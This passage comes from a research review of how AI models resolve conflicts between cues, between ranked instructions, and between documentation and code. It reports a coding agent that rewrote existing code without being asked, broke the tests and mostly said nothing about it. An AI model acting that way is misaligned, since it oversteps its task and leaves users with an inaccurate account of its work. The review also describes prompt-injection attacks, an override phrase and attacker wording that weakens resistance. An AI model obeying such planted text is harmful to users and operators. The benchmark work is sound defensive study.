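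|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The models' preferences reflected both cues, but the models weighted them differently from an observer who takes each at full strength. The researchers also damaged the cues in other ways, blacking out parts of the pictures and making the passages vaguer, so that a clearly visible brand name on a pair of skis became partial lettering and then disappeared. The original weights predicted the new preferences about as well as newly fitted ones. Three larger models gave similar results, with an R² between 0.76 and 0.87.

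Letting the influence of one cue depend on the strength of the other improved the predictions by at most 0.001, which suggests that the models simply added up what each cue contributed. An observer using causal inference, who suspected that a passage was about a different scene, would discount it more when the picture clearly contradicted it. The models seem not to have done this.

With the formula, Barua and colleagues could reinterpret the supposed faith in text. Undamaged passages supplied on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as undamaged pictures, which is unsurprising because a passage states its answer and a picture needs interpretation. A model can therefore follow the text while giving the picture more weight. The averages for Qwen3.5-4B show how this works:

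| Questions about | Text evidence | Text weight | Image evidence | Image weight | Prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4.36 | 0.54 | −3.03 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.0 |
| Photographs | 6.13 | 0.43 | −3.01 | 0.76 | −0.15 | 0.2 |
| Real-world scenes | 4.77 | 0.48 | −1.65 | 0.71 | −0.10 | 1.0 |

The picture has the higher weight in every row, but the sum clearly favours the text for scenes, where the pictures supply little evidence. With equal weights, the sum would favour the text in all three rows. GLM-4.6V-Flash also gave pictures more weight. Gemma3-4B weighted the two about equally or gave text modestly more weight, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text up to 1.45 times the weight of pictures.

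This explains the earlier results well, but it doesn't show that the models were right to follow the text. The formula's "evidence" measures how much a passage influences the model, whether or not it should. A fluent false description counts as strong evidence because the model relies on it when there is no other information. Some of what Deng and colleagues called blind faith may therefore be counted as evidence. The false text in their tests still caused real harm by making most models give wrong answers.

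Findings also differ on how stable the preferences are. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that the same conflict can produce different answers depending on how the evidence is presented to the model. The preferred source changed with the set of questions, the order of the inputs and the make-up of the evidence, and no single factor reliably predicted it. Barua and colleagues always put the picture before the passage and fitted separate weights for each set of questions. Their weights are stable across kinds of damage, but that doesn't show that a model would keep the same weights in other formats.

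### A sentence and a picture about the same position

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, returned to a task in which the answer can fall between two cues. Six vision-language models estimated the position of a red marker on a ruled line from a picture and a sentence. The researchers blurred the marker by six different amounts and made the sentence less precise in six steps, from an exact position to a range covering half the line. In the conflict trials, the two cues differed by 5% or 10% of the line's length.

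All six models gave the picture more weight when an ideal observer would have done so, but they adjusted too little. When the ideal weight rose by 0.10, Qwen3-VL-32B raised the weight it gave the picture by about 0.08, and Phi-4-multimodal by only about 0.01. The other four models were in between. The adjustment also depended on a legible scale. Without the ruler, most models nearly ignored the picture, though an ideal observer would still have given it a little weight.

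Depending on the model, 39% to 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of the range given in the sentence. A model with an average image weight of 0.3 may therefore have copied the sentence in most trials and relied on the picture in the others.

This result and the finding that models blend evidence can both hold, because the two experiments measured different things. Barua and colleagues measured the probabilities of two answers, while Xie and Alanwar recorded only the answer a model gave, using a setting that makes it choose the most probable output each time. A model's probabilities can shift gradually while its answer switches abruptly from following one cue to following the other.

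Here too, not every model relied too much on text. When Qwen3-VL-32B was given a clear picture and a sentence stating the exact position, it gave the picture a weight of 0.70, even though the sentence already contained the answer.

Xie and Alanwar also tested a conflict between a picture and what models know from training. They coloured bananas purple and asked for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object" inside a box. Models were 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour in the picture when the question said "the banana". As the researchers removed colour from the photographs, the name's influence grew relative to the remaining evidence in five of the six models. A prior should behave roughly this way, but the result also means that a model may rely on old knowledge when its current view is poor.

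### Robots with a swapped instruction

The same researchers tested two robot policies, programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They used a simulator, where they could start the robot in one scene and give it the instruction for a different task that was possible there.

In one group of scenes, each scene allowed ten tasks, so only the instruction identified the right one. When the instruction was swapped for a different one, the policy OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 97% of runs. In a second group, each arrangement of objects had always been paired with one task during training. When the instruction was swapped in these scenes, the policy carried out the usual task in at least 97% of runs and the instructed one in at most 1%. It performed the usual task just as well when the instruction was gibberish.

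The arrangement of objects works like a stale cue in this test. It correctly predicted the task throughout training but no longer did, and nothing in the scene showed the change. The instruction did, but the policy had learned to act without using instructions in these scenes.

In scenes of this kind, the second policy, π0.5, carried out the instructed task in 28% of runs, the usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. The failure rate may have been high because the two cues called for incompatible movements, but the experiment didn't establish the cause.

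Xie and Alanwar suspected that policies stop using an instruction when it adds nothing to what the image already shows. To test this, they trained a policy with a coloured square in every image that identified the task. If only predictive value in training mattered, the policy should have started to rely on the square. Instead, it followed conflicting instructions in 92% of runs, compared with 93% for a policy that had never seen the square. This is probably because the policy could already use instructions before this training and didn't need to learn a second cue. Which cue a policy relies on can therefore depend on which it learned first, even if another is equally good.

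### Written reports from sources with a record

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) moved from pictures to written reports, which are closer to the documents an agent has to judge. The researchers wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree about, for example, where an item is or which version of a plan applies. In one test, one source had been correct in seven of its last eight reports and the other in only four of its last eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged. They separately asked which source had the better record.

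Nearly all the larger models could identify the better source, but they differed widely in whether they used this information. The table shows results for some of the 13 models. An effect of 70 points means that a model chose an answer 70 percentage points more often when the researchers gave the source of that answer the better record or the later observation.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of a later observation |
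|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 44 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 68 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 25 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 58 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 87 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 100 points |

When there are two possibilities, a source that is right half the time provides no information. An ideal observer would side with the other source, and so reverse its choice completely after the swap, as GPT-6 Sol did. But a complete reversal doesn't show how much weight a model gives to the records, because even a slight preference for the better source could determine every choice. If the swap has no effect on a model's choices, the model may still give the records some weight but give another cue more.

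Some models were sensitive to the order of the reports in the text, which should make no difference. Qwen3.5-27B was swayed strongly by the time of an observation, but almost as strongly by the order, and favored the last report. InternVL3.5-14B favored the first. GPT-6 Sol responded to the time and was almost unaffected by the order.

The experiment also included copied evidence, which the theory section identified as a trap. Qwen3.5-27B handled it well in one comparison. Repeating a report changed its choices by only 2 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same observation changed them by 6, while a separate observation from the second speaker changed them by 59. Repetition alone changed Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17 points. The effect of independence could vary even for a single model, depending on how the evidence was arranged. For GPT-6 Sol, it was 42 points in this comparison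 and less than 1 in another.

Changing the prompt made two of the three models the researchers studied further rely much more on track records. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the records from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. Qwen3.6-27B ended at a similar level. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed its use of the records. The two larger models could evidently use track records, but often didn't until they were told why the records mattered.

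### Why a blurred picture differs from an old note

The experiments with pictures show that many models gradually rely less on a cue as it gets visibly worse. They can do this without judging whether the cue is trustworthy, because blurring a picture makes a model less certain about what it shows, which automatically reduces the picture's influence. The outdated line about print in CLAUDE.md is still legible, so a model that only discounts visibly damaged cues would give it full weight.

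Zhang, Jiang and Lu came closest to testing how models handle a cue's age, since their models had to compare observations made at different times. But the scenarios stated those times, whereas an agent usually has to find out when somebody wrote a note and then judge whether the code has changed since.

These experiments hardly tested how models respond to authority. The passages and reports were evidence about facts, and although the robots received instructions, no second person gave them a conflicting order. How strongly a model favors text over pictures therefore doesn't predict whether it would follow a system prompt over a user.

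The vision-language models also answered one short question at a time, saw both cues at once, and couldn't look for a third. An agent, by contrast, may have read a file fifty steps earlier and can often reopen it. The robots acted over many steps but couldn't ask which task was intended. To test whether an agent notices that it should check, and checks before it changes anything, an experiment has to make checking possible.

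## Contradictory instructions: the written rules and the tests

More evidence can't settle a conflict between two people's wishes, such as when the company asks for English and the customer asks for French. Companies that train AI models therefore write an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources by authority to determine whose instruction a model should follow when they conflict.

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking system messages first, user messages second and tool outputs last, and trained models to respect this order. Most later work builds on this ranking. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that it covers two well-known kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to talk a model out of its safety instructions. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file,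 where an agent may read and obey them. Both attacks work only if the model follows a lower-ranked source over a higher-ranked one.

### OpenAI's rules for conflicts

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels of authority and a sixth category for text that has none. In the version of 27 October 2025, they are:

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
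| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or system messages | Root rules; OpenAI can also change them through system messages |
| Developer | Companies and programmers who build products on the models | Root and system instructions |
| User | People who use those products | Anything from the developer level up |
| Guideline | Default habits in the Spec | Developers and users, even without saying so |
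| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text, attached files, images and the model's own earlier messages | Not applicable |

OpenAI reserves the "system" level for its own messages, so the system prompt that a shop writes for its customer service assistant belongs to the developer level.

A model first collects every instruction that might apply and gives each the rank of the message it arrived in. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranked one, has been replaced by a later message of the same rank, or looks like a mistake. It should follow the rest. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints but no solutions, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should offer another hint. In another, the assistant in a recipe app should decline to report sports news because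 the request doesn't fit the app's purpose, even though the developer never banned sports.

When two messages of equal rank conflict, the later one takes precedence. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject or is still relying on what they said earlier, the model should assume that the earlier context still applies if that is plausible, but discount it according to how much time has passed between the messages. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

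The rules are less clear about two contradictory lines in a single message. Under OpenAI's general statement, "a later instruction at the same authority" takes precedence, but its fuller definition mentions only later messages. Such a contradiction may also be a slip, such as a forgotten "not", and in that case the model should ask before it does anything with serious consequences.

OpenAI has changed the ranking before. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that the level now called root had the same authority as the system level until September 2025. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements, reports that the revision of 29 October 2026 groups the guidance around five values, the first of which is "faithfulness to human intent". Researchers have mostly tested models released before this revision, so the older text better reflects what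 OpenAI wanted from them.

### Why tool output has no authority of its own

If an agent obeyed every instruction it read, anyone could control it by getting it to read a web page or email they had written. OpenAI therefore wants models to treat instructions in tool output as information rather than commands. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction for visiting language models to add a certain link to their replies, the model should leave the link out.

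The page can still be good evidence of facts such as a museum's closing time. But planted text can also imitate evidence. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model has to judge whether comments are spam, and one comment advertises a digital coin and includes a note to language models that the comment is definitely not spam. The model should still classify it as spam.

A coding agent shouldn't ignore every instruction in a file, however, because people who ask for a new feature usually expect it to follow the project's AGENTS.md and the comments in the code. OpenAI added an exception for such instructions in October 2025 and explains it as implicit delegation, meaning that the user passes some of their authority to the project's files. How much the agent should trust a file depends on where it found the file and how much the user probably knows about it. An AGENTS.md in the working folder is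 more trustworthy than a stray text file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves no trust. If an instruction may be intended but could do serious damage, the agent should ask the user. If little is at stake, it can follow its best guess and tell the user clearly what it assumed.

Delegation can also be explicit. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a company that tells its assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker. The assistant follows the checker because the company gave it authority. That authority doesn't extend to a document that merely claims to contain the checker's decision. Even explicit delegation has limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to carry out new security procedures from the company wiki, and these include switching off two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrator rights. The agent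 should stop and ask, since somebody may have tampered with the page.

### The case for ranking by authority, and against it

A ranking is useful because it settles conflicts in advance. People need such rules too. Before a mid-air collision in 2002, a crew received opposite orders from an air traffic controller and an onboard warning system.

Ranking instructions also protects a model from clever arguments. OpenAI wants models to ignore lower-ranked text when they interpret higher-ranked rules, even if it contains a claim that thousands of people will die or a seemingly logical proof that the rules permit an exception. An agent that judged every instruction on its merits would be easier to manipulate, because an attacker could keep trying new arguments until one worked.

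Companies also need to know how their products will behave. The maths tutor is of little use to a school if any student can switch it off with one sentence. OpenAI gives developers a lot of freedom to restrict users, partly on the grounds that it expects overly restrictive products to lose customers to better ones. That argument is weaker when users can't see the restrictions and so can't easily use them to choose between products, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know what a developer's messages contain.

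The main objection is that a source's rank doesn't show whether it is correct or up to date. For example, a shop's system prompt, written in spring, might give customers 60 days to return goods. In summer the shop cuts this to 30 days and updates its website but forgets to update the prompt. When a customer asks in autumn, the highest-ranked source is wrong and the website, which reaches the agent as tool output, is right. The rule that later instructions override earlier ones doesn't help, because it applies only between sources of equal rank. A notes file that no longer matches the code creates the same problem.

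This is a strong objection to using rank to settle facts, but OpenAI's rules don't require that. They let a model believe what a tool reports and set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken, but they don't specify how strong the suspicion has to be. If the prompt is worded as an order, such as "Tell customers they have 60 days", a model trained to obey the shop may never check the website. Ranking is therefore a reasonable way to decide whose wishes count, but the agent still has to work out whether those wishes rest on outdated facts.

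Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, that a handful of ranks based on fixed roles is too few to express the distinctions a model may need to make. In a group chat, the administrators, moderators and ordinary members may all write to the model as "users". A coding agent may receive notes from several levels of an organization, and a research agent may use sources that deserve very different amounts of trust.

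### Tests with two ranks

Writing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. When OpenAI measured how well its models complied with the whole Model Spec, GPT-4o scored 72% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, but the scores also cover matters such as personality and tone.

IH-Benchmark is a more direct test. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer wrote 2,323 scenarios in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one. In some, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids, such as using a particular word. In others, the user sets a harmless task and a tool returns text with a planted instruction, for example in a software project's README file. The researchers ran 32 model configurations five times each and counted how often the models met the higher-ranked requirement.

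| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96% | 93% |
| Grok 4.20 | 93% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60% | 5% |
| Average of all 32 | 85% | 70% |

Grok 4.20 was good at defending the system prompt but easy to hijack through a web page. On conflicts with tool output, the 19 closed models, which people can use only through the companies that run them, averaged 79%. The 13 open models, which anyone can download, averaged 56%. Without a conflict, the models passed 97 to 98% of comparable tasks, so they could mostly interpret the instructions correctly. Few of the results are explained by models refusing to do anything, although that would have passed many of the tests. In a sample of 10,000 successful replies to conflicts with tool output, 96% also completed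 the user's task fully or substantially.

Models resisted some instructions much better than others. They resisted 94% of the time when text planted in a tool output told them to close other customers' support tickets, but only half the time when it asked for a change in the form of the answer, such as another language or an added disclaimer. Perhaps the more harmful actions looked more suspicious. Models kept to the system prompt's ban on a single tool in 90% of cases, but to a ban on all tools in only 53%.

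Wording also made a large difference. Models followed a plainly stated system prompt rule in 78% of direct conflicts. This rose to 93% when the rule included clauses that closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override it. A detailed warning about instructions planted in tool output raised average resistance from 63% to 76%, but the gain varied by model. Grok 4.20 went from 31% to 89%, while Nova 2 Lite rose only from 32% to 35%. Attackers can also make their instructions more effective through wording. Average resistance fell from 75% with a plainly worded instruction to 64% when the text was formatted to look separate from the tool's data, acknowledged the real content and asked the model to pause its task.

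IH-Benchmark can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of order, because the system prompt always came before the user's message and the user's task always came before the tool output. A model that followed whichever instruction came first would have looked obedient, and one that followed whichever came last would have looked easy to hijack, even if rank had no effect on either.

### Tests with up to twelve ranks

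Zhang and colleagues published their benchmark, ManyIH, in April 2026. It gives each instruction a numbered rank, and when two instructions conflict, the model has to follow the one with the lower number. If the numbers are equal, it has to follow the later instruction. In the 427 coding tasks, the model solves a small programming problem while following 12 style instructions, such as indenting by two spaces, by four spaces or with tabs. The other 426 tasks come from 46 kinds of agent and use up to seven ranks. The researchers assigned the numbers at random, so a model couldn't succeed by guessing which instruction sounded more important.

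Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, with 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%, and the smallest Qwen 3.5 model scored 4.1%. A model could fail most tasks and still choose the right instruction most of the time, because to pass it had to follow every winning instruction, and in the coding tasks the program also had to work. A coding task has six winning style instructions on average, so a model that got each one right 90% of the time, independently, would pass at most 53% of these tasks. The scoring also contained some errors, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that a perfect model could have scored at least about 80%.

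Comparing tasks with the same number of winning instructions gives a better measure of how hard ranking is. When the researchers went from six ranks without conflicts to 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts, accuracy on coding tasks dropped by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, so the conflicts themselves made the tasks harder.

GPT-5.4's accuracy on coding tasks rose from 16% without reasoning to 61% at high reasoning effort. But Zhang and colleagues found that models were sensitive to how the ranks were written. When they replaced the numbering with a scale on which higher values won, keeping the instructions in the same rank order, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points on the coding tasks. When they changed the values slightly without changing their order, between 8% and 17% of the tasks switched between pass and fail in five of six models. Some of these switches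 may be ordinary variation between runs, but the 8-point losses suggest that even leading models did more than compare ranks.

### The same words in a different place

A system prompt differs from a user message in several ways: it usually comes first, the software marks it as a system message, and it reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these differences with WhoWins, a benchmark published in October 2026. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed its position, the role of the message that carried it, or the label above it.

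The benchmark has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. The instructions concern which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format an answer, in which order to take three steps, or whether to refuse an action. They come from five sources: the operator (the company that deploys the agent), the project's configuration, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. In one scenario, a model has to write data for a program, and each source specifies a different style for the field names, such as accountName, account-name or ACCOUNT_NAME. Qwen3-8B reread the configuration with its tool and used the capitals specified in the tool result, although Wallace's ranking puts tool results last.

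Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons before it answers. That gave 26 configurations and 1,887,356 replies, which a program scored without using another AI model. The percentages below are shares of decided replies, those that clearly followed one of the instructions.

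| Instruction followed | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later of two lines from the user, a tool or memory | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Operator's line, placed first, against a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

The first two rows use the same two lines, one from the user and one from a memory note. When both lines were in the message that set the task, every configuration mostly followed the first. When each line was in its own message, the rate of following the first fell by 20 to 61 points, and 16 of the 26 configurations mostly followed the later one. So the order of two lines can have opposite effects depending on whether they share a message. The single-message result also contradicts the simple rule that the latest instruction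 wins. If someone adds a correction at the end of a long message but leaves the old line at the top, the model may follow the old line.

The last row comes closest to testing the hierarchy, under which an operator's policy at the start of the conversation should take priority over anything a user, a tool or a memory note asks for later. In the replies the table counts, the Qwen models usually followed the later request, while the gpt-oss models usually followed the operator, which fits OpenAI's training of those models to rank developers above users. But the table leaves out replies in which the model took no action, and these were common for gpt-oss. When they are included, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator in 51% of usable replies and gpt-oss-20b in 35%. The two families also use different chat formats, so training may not be the only reason they differ.

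To isolate the effect of the role, the researchers put the operator's line first in the conversation, either in the real system message or in a user message with the same label. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, all 26 configurations followed the line less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 points. This apparent reversal of the hierarchy may be due to the position of the tool descriptions. The chat formats put these in the system message too, so they sat beside the line there but came before it when it was in the user message. In formatting tasks, which had no task tools, none of the configurations showed the drop. gpt-oss followed the line more often from the system message, by 11 to 14 points in formatting tasks and by 19 to 26 points when the task was to order steps or refuse an action.

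Models followed the policy more often when it was moved to the end. The gpt-oss models followed a developer message in last place 88% of the time, compared with 54 to 63% for the same labelled text in a user message, so the role has some influence. Qwen 3 followed the policy 20 to 48 percentage points more often after the move, but did so more than half the time in only three of ten configurations. The Qwen 3.5 format doesn't allow a late system message. Putting important rules last may help a developer, but a planted instruction in a recent tool output has the same advantage.

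Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the instructions in WhoWins, most of which were single lines. In 50 scenarios, the researchers surrounded these instructions with realistic text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words. This made the gpt-oss models follow the operator's line 15 to 30 percentage points less often, while the Qwen models' rates rose in some cases and fell in others. The percentages in the table are therefore poor predictors of how any particular product will behave, although the large effects of position are hard to dismiss.

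### How much the ranking decides

If an AI model has a stable ranking of sources, its choices between two sources should predict its choices among three or five. Suppose it follows the user twice as often as a tool, and a tool twice as often as a memory note. Under a standard model of choice, the three sources have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, so when all three conflict, the AI should follow them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time.

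Laddha and colleagues tested predictions of this kind, scoring them on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for knowing how often each line had actually won in that arrangement. Predictions based only on the order of the conflicting lines scored 50 to 62% for Qwen 3, 5 to 50% for Qwen 3.5 and 1 to 27% for gpt-oss. Adding a strength for each source improved the predictions for both gpt-oss models and 10 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations. In Qwen 3, order therefore affects the outcome much more than rank does, and there is little sign of a stable ranking. In gpt-oss, the source matters a good deal, but position and the type of task still change the outcome.

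Taking the task's position into account improved predictions for all 26 configurations. Qwen 3 was more likely to follow the later of two lines if that line came after the task, possibly because a line after the task looks like a correction to it.

These results don't measure how position affects the leading closed models, because WhoWins covers only open ones. Companies add hidden instructions to the models they host, which would make the experiment hard to control. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the higher-ranked instruction in more than 90% of the conflicts in IH-Benchmark, so they did not simply follow the last instruction, which the Qwen models often did. It is still unclear whether they were responding to rank or to which instruction came first, and their losses in ManyIH show that presentation also affects them. Both models date from early 2026, and OpenAI has since released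 GPT-6.2 Astra, which Releasebot lists under November 2026, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

Telling a model explicitly which instructions take priority helps, especially if it can reason first. When Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions by priority, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the numbering in 76% of decided replies without reasoning and 95% with it. Still, none of the 26 configurations reliably kept even two priorities in order in 95% of usable replies. A company that can't risk a mistake should therefore remove contradictions from its instructions where it can, and test the placement of the rules that remain.

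The models also seldom mentioned the conflict. At most 2.9% of decided replies to two-way conflicts flagged it or hedged, according to a search for typical phrases, which may have missed unusual wording. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should normally ignore an instruction that a higher-ranked one overrides, so silence is sometimes acceptable. For example, a tutor needn't mention its instructions every time a student asks for a solution. But when two lines of equal rank contradict each other, somebody has probably made a mistake or forgotten to delete an old line. If the model follows one without comment, the user may not notice that it ignored the other, and the contradiction remains for the next session.

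## Tests with outdated documentation

An instruction can also conflict with the facts of a project, as the line about print in CLAUDE.md does once the code has switched to the logger. Xu and Wu tested how agents handle such conflicts. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests and an instruction file that disagreed with the code. They then asked two commercial coding agents to add a feature to each project.

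Each feature required four or five choices between two conventions. The choices came from 16 kinds, such as how to report messages or store amounts of money. The feature requests never mentioned conventions. For each kind, the file specified one convention in some projects and its alternative in the rest, such as print or the logger for messages, so an agent's own preference favoured neither the file nor the code.

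The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. Two of the four runs were done without added instructions. For the other two, the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects, had an extra sentence with instructions to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply.

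| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

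Without the sentence, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%, and the rest matched neither. With the sentence, they followed the code in 91.4%.

Claude Code clearly noticed the conflict, since it reported it in all but one run, but it still followed the file in 86% of its choices. One reply listed four modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Claude Code followed the file less than half the time only in choices about money and configuration.

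Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two runs. In 20 runs it also changed the existing code to match AGENTS.md, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of these runs. In one project, for example, AGENTS.md specified plain text constants, so Codex CLI removed a named list of values that the tests needed to load.

The rewrites are hard to defend, since nobody had asked for them and 18 of the 20 final replies didn't mention the conflict. Claude Code's behaviour is easier to excuse. Because the conventions appeared in both directions, an agent couldn't tell from them alone which source was out of date. Claude Code followed an explicit rule and told the user about the mismatch, so the user could at least correct it.

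### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute their results to how the file and the code reach the model. The file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which the instruction hierarchy ranks lower. They correctly predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence favouring the code would reverse the outcome because it is also an instruction.

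But other explanations make the same predictions. The file states a rule, while an agent has to infer one from examples in the code. If agents simply prefer explicit rules to examples, they will follow the file, and switch to the code when they are given another explicit rule to do so. The position of the sentence may also have made agents more likely to follow it. Both agents place the user's personal file before the project's file in the same message, and Laddha and colleagues found that open models mostly follow the first of two conflicting lines in one message.

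The sentence gave the code precedence but also asked for a list of inconsistencies, which may have made Codex CLI look for conflicts it would otherwise have ignored. A cleaner test would change only how the agent receives the sources, for example by moving the line about print into an ordinary file that the agent has to open, or by pasting the code into the user's message.

An earlier experiment comes close to the first of these tests. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md, in projects whose existing code broke either four or all ten of them. Agents then wrote new functions, receiving each task only after finishing the previous one. In all 39 trials, they followed STYLE.md on every decision where it conflicted with the existing code, even when that meant writing worse code than the project already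 had, for example by storing money in a form that causes rounding errors.

Claude Code and Codex CLI don't load a file called STYLE.md automatically, so the agents probably opened it with a tool and received both the rules and the code as tool output. If so, agents can follow a document over conflicting code even when the document doesn't arrive as an instruction. However, in at least one version of the experiment, the tasks told agents to reread the document, which gave it some of the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether agents followed the document because of its authority, its prose form, or the order in which they read the sources.

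They also measured how much harm a bad standard does. In this comparison, the existing code always used the better form, and each condition had ten trials of 12 tasks.

| What the agent had besides the code | Decisions that used the better form |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard | 33% |
| A standard that demanded the worse form | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it in place. The middle row also shows that the code was a weak cue in this test, since agents followed its example in only a third of their decisions even when nothing contradicted it. Agents therefore didn't need to rank the file highly to follow it over the code, and a team that deletes its file can't rely on them to copy the code.

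### Whether the file or the code should win

The best argument for following the code is that the project runs on it. New code has to work with the existing modules, which tests check regularly, while a notes file can be wrong for months without causing an error. An agent also loses little by ignoring a line that only describes what the code does. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, a study of when descriptions of code help, found that a description made no difference to whether agents succeeded if it only restated readable code.

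The same study also gives a reason to follow the file. In three small projects, the researchers described intended behaviour that the code didn't enforce, and agents could learn what to do only from the description.

The file can also be newer than the code. Suppose the warehouse team decides to replace print with the logger, writes "Use the logger" in CLAUDE.md, and plans to convert its 30 old modules over the next few months. The file is now right and the code is outdated. An agent following Xu and Wu's sentence would write the next module with print, and the team would have a 31st module to convert. Xu and Wu tested the sentence only in projects where they had designated the file as outdated. The 91.4% therefore shows that agents obey the sentence, but not that they can tell an old rule from a new one.

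Half of the STYLE.md experiment resembles such a migration. In those trials, the document described good practice, such as storing money in whole cents and recording time zones, while the existing code did the opposite. The agents wrote better code by following the document. With the added sentence, they would presumably have copied the old mistakes.

Files often do contain new rules. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared old and new versions of skill files, which are instructions for a particular kind of work. It used 80 tasks from 57 projects. For each task, the new version added a rule that named something in the project, such as a command or a file. Four agents took the required action more often with the new version, by an average of 23 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 62% of the time with the old version, so agents can sometimes work out a new rule without reading it.

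How often a fixed rule in favour of either source is right therefore depends on how often each source is outdated. If the file is outdated in 80% of conflicts and the code in the other 20%, always following the code is wrong in 20% of conflicts and always following the file in 80%. Neither Xu and Wu nor Mohammadi and colleagues measured these proportions. Even if the code were usually right, checking would often be worthwhile, since an agent can usually find out in seconds when a line was last changed. The date isn't always conclusive, since somebody may have edited the line for another reason, but a rule written last week in a project full of old modules probably describes how the code is meant to change.

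Xu and Wu suggest training models to check descriptions against the code while still following rules. This is better than a blanket preference for code, but a line such as "Use the logger" could be either a description or a rule. Teams can remove the ambiguity by writing that new code uses the logger and older modules still use print, which matches both the plan and the present code.

Agents seem to rarely check code against documentation on their own. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of real development sessions, found no case in which an agent explicitly used documentation to check whether code was correct.

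### Commands and folders that no longer exist

A wrong convention usually causes no error. For example, a program runs whether it prints messages or logs them. An outdated command or location should be easier to catch because it fails when an agent uses it. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real lines, each in a different instruction file, that had been correct until somebody moved part of the code. Maintainers had since edited the files 2, 13 and 4 times without correcting the lines.

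The first line came from pyflow, a program that analyses Python code, and gave a command for running tests in a folder that had moved. The second came from cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, and gave the old location of a piece of code. The third came from a procedure for adding a component to a project called aghub, and placed the new code in a folder that no longer existed.

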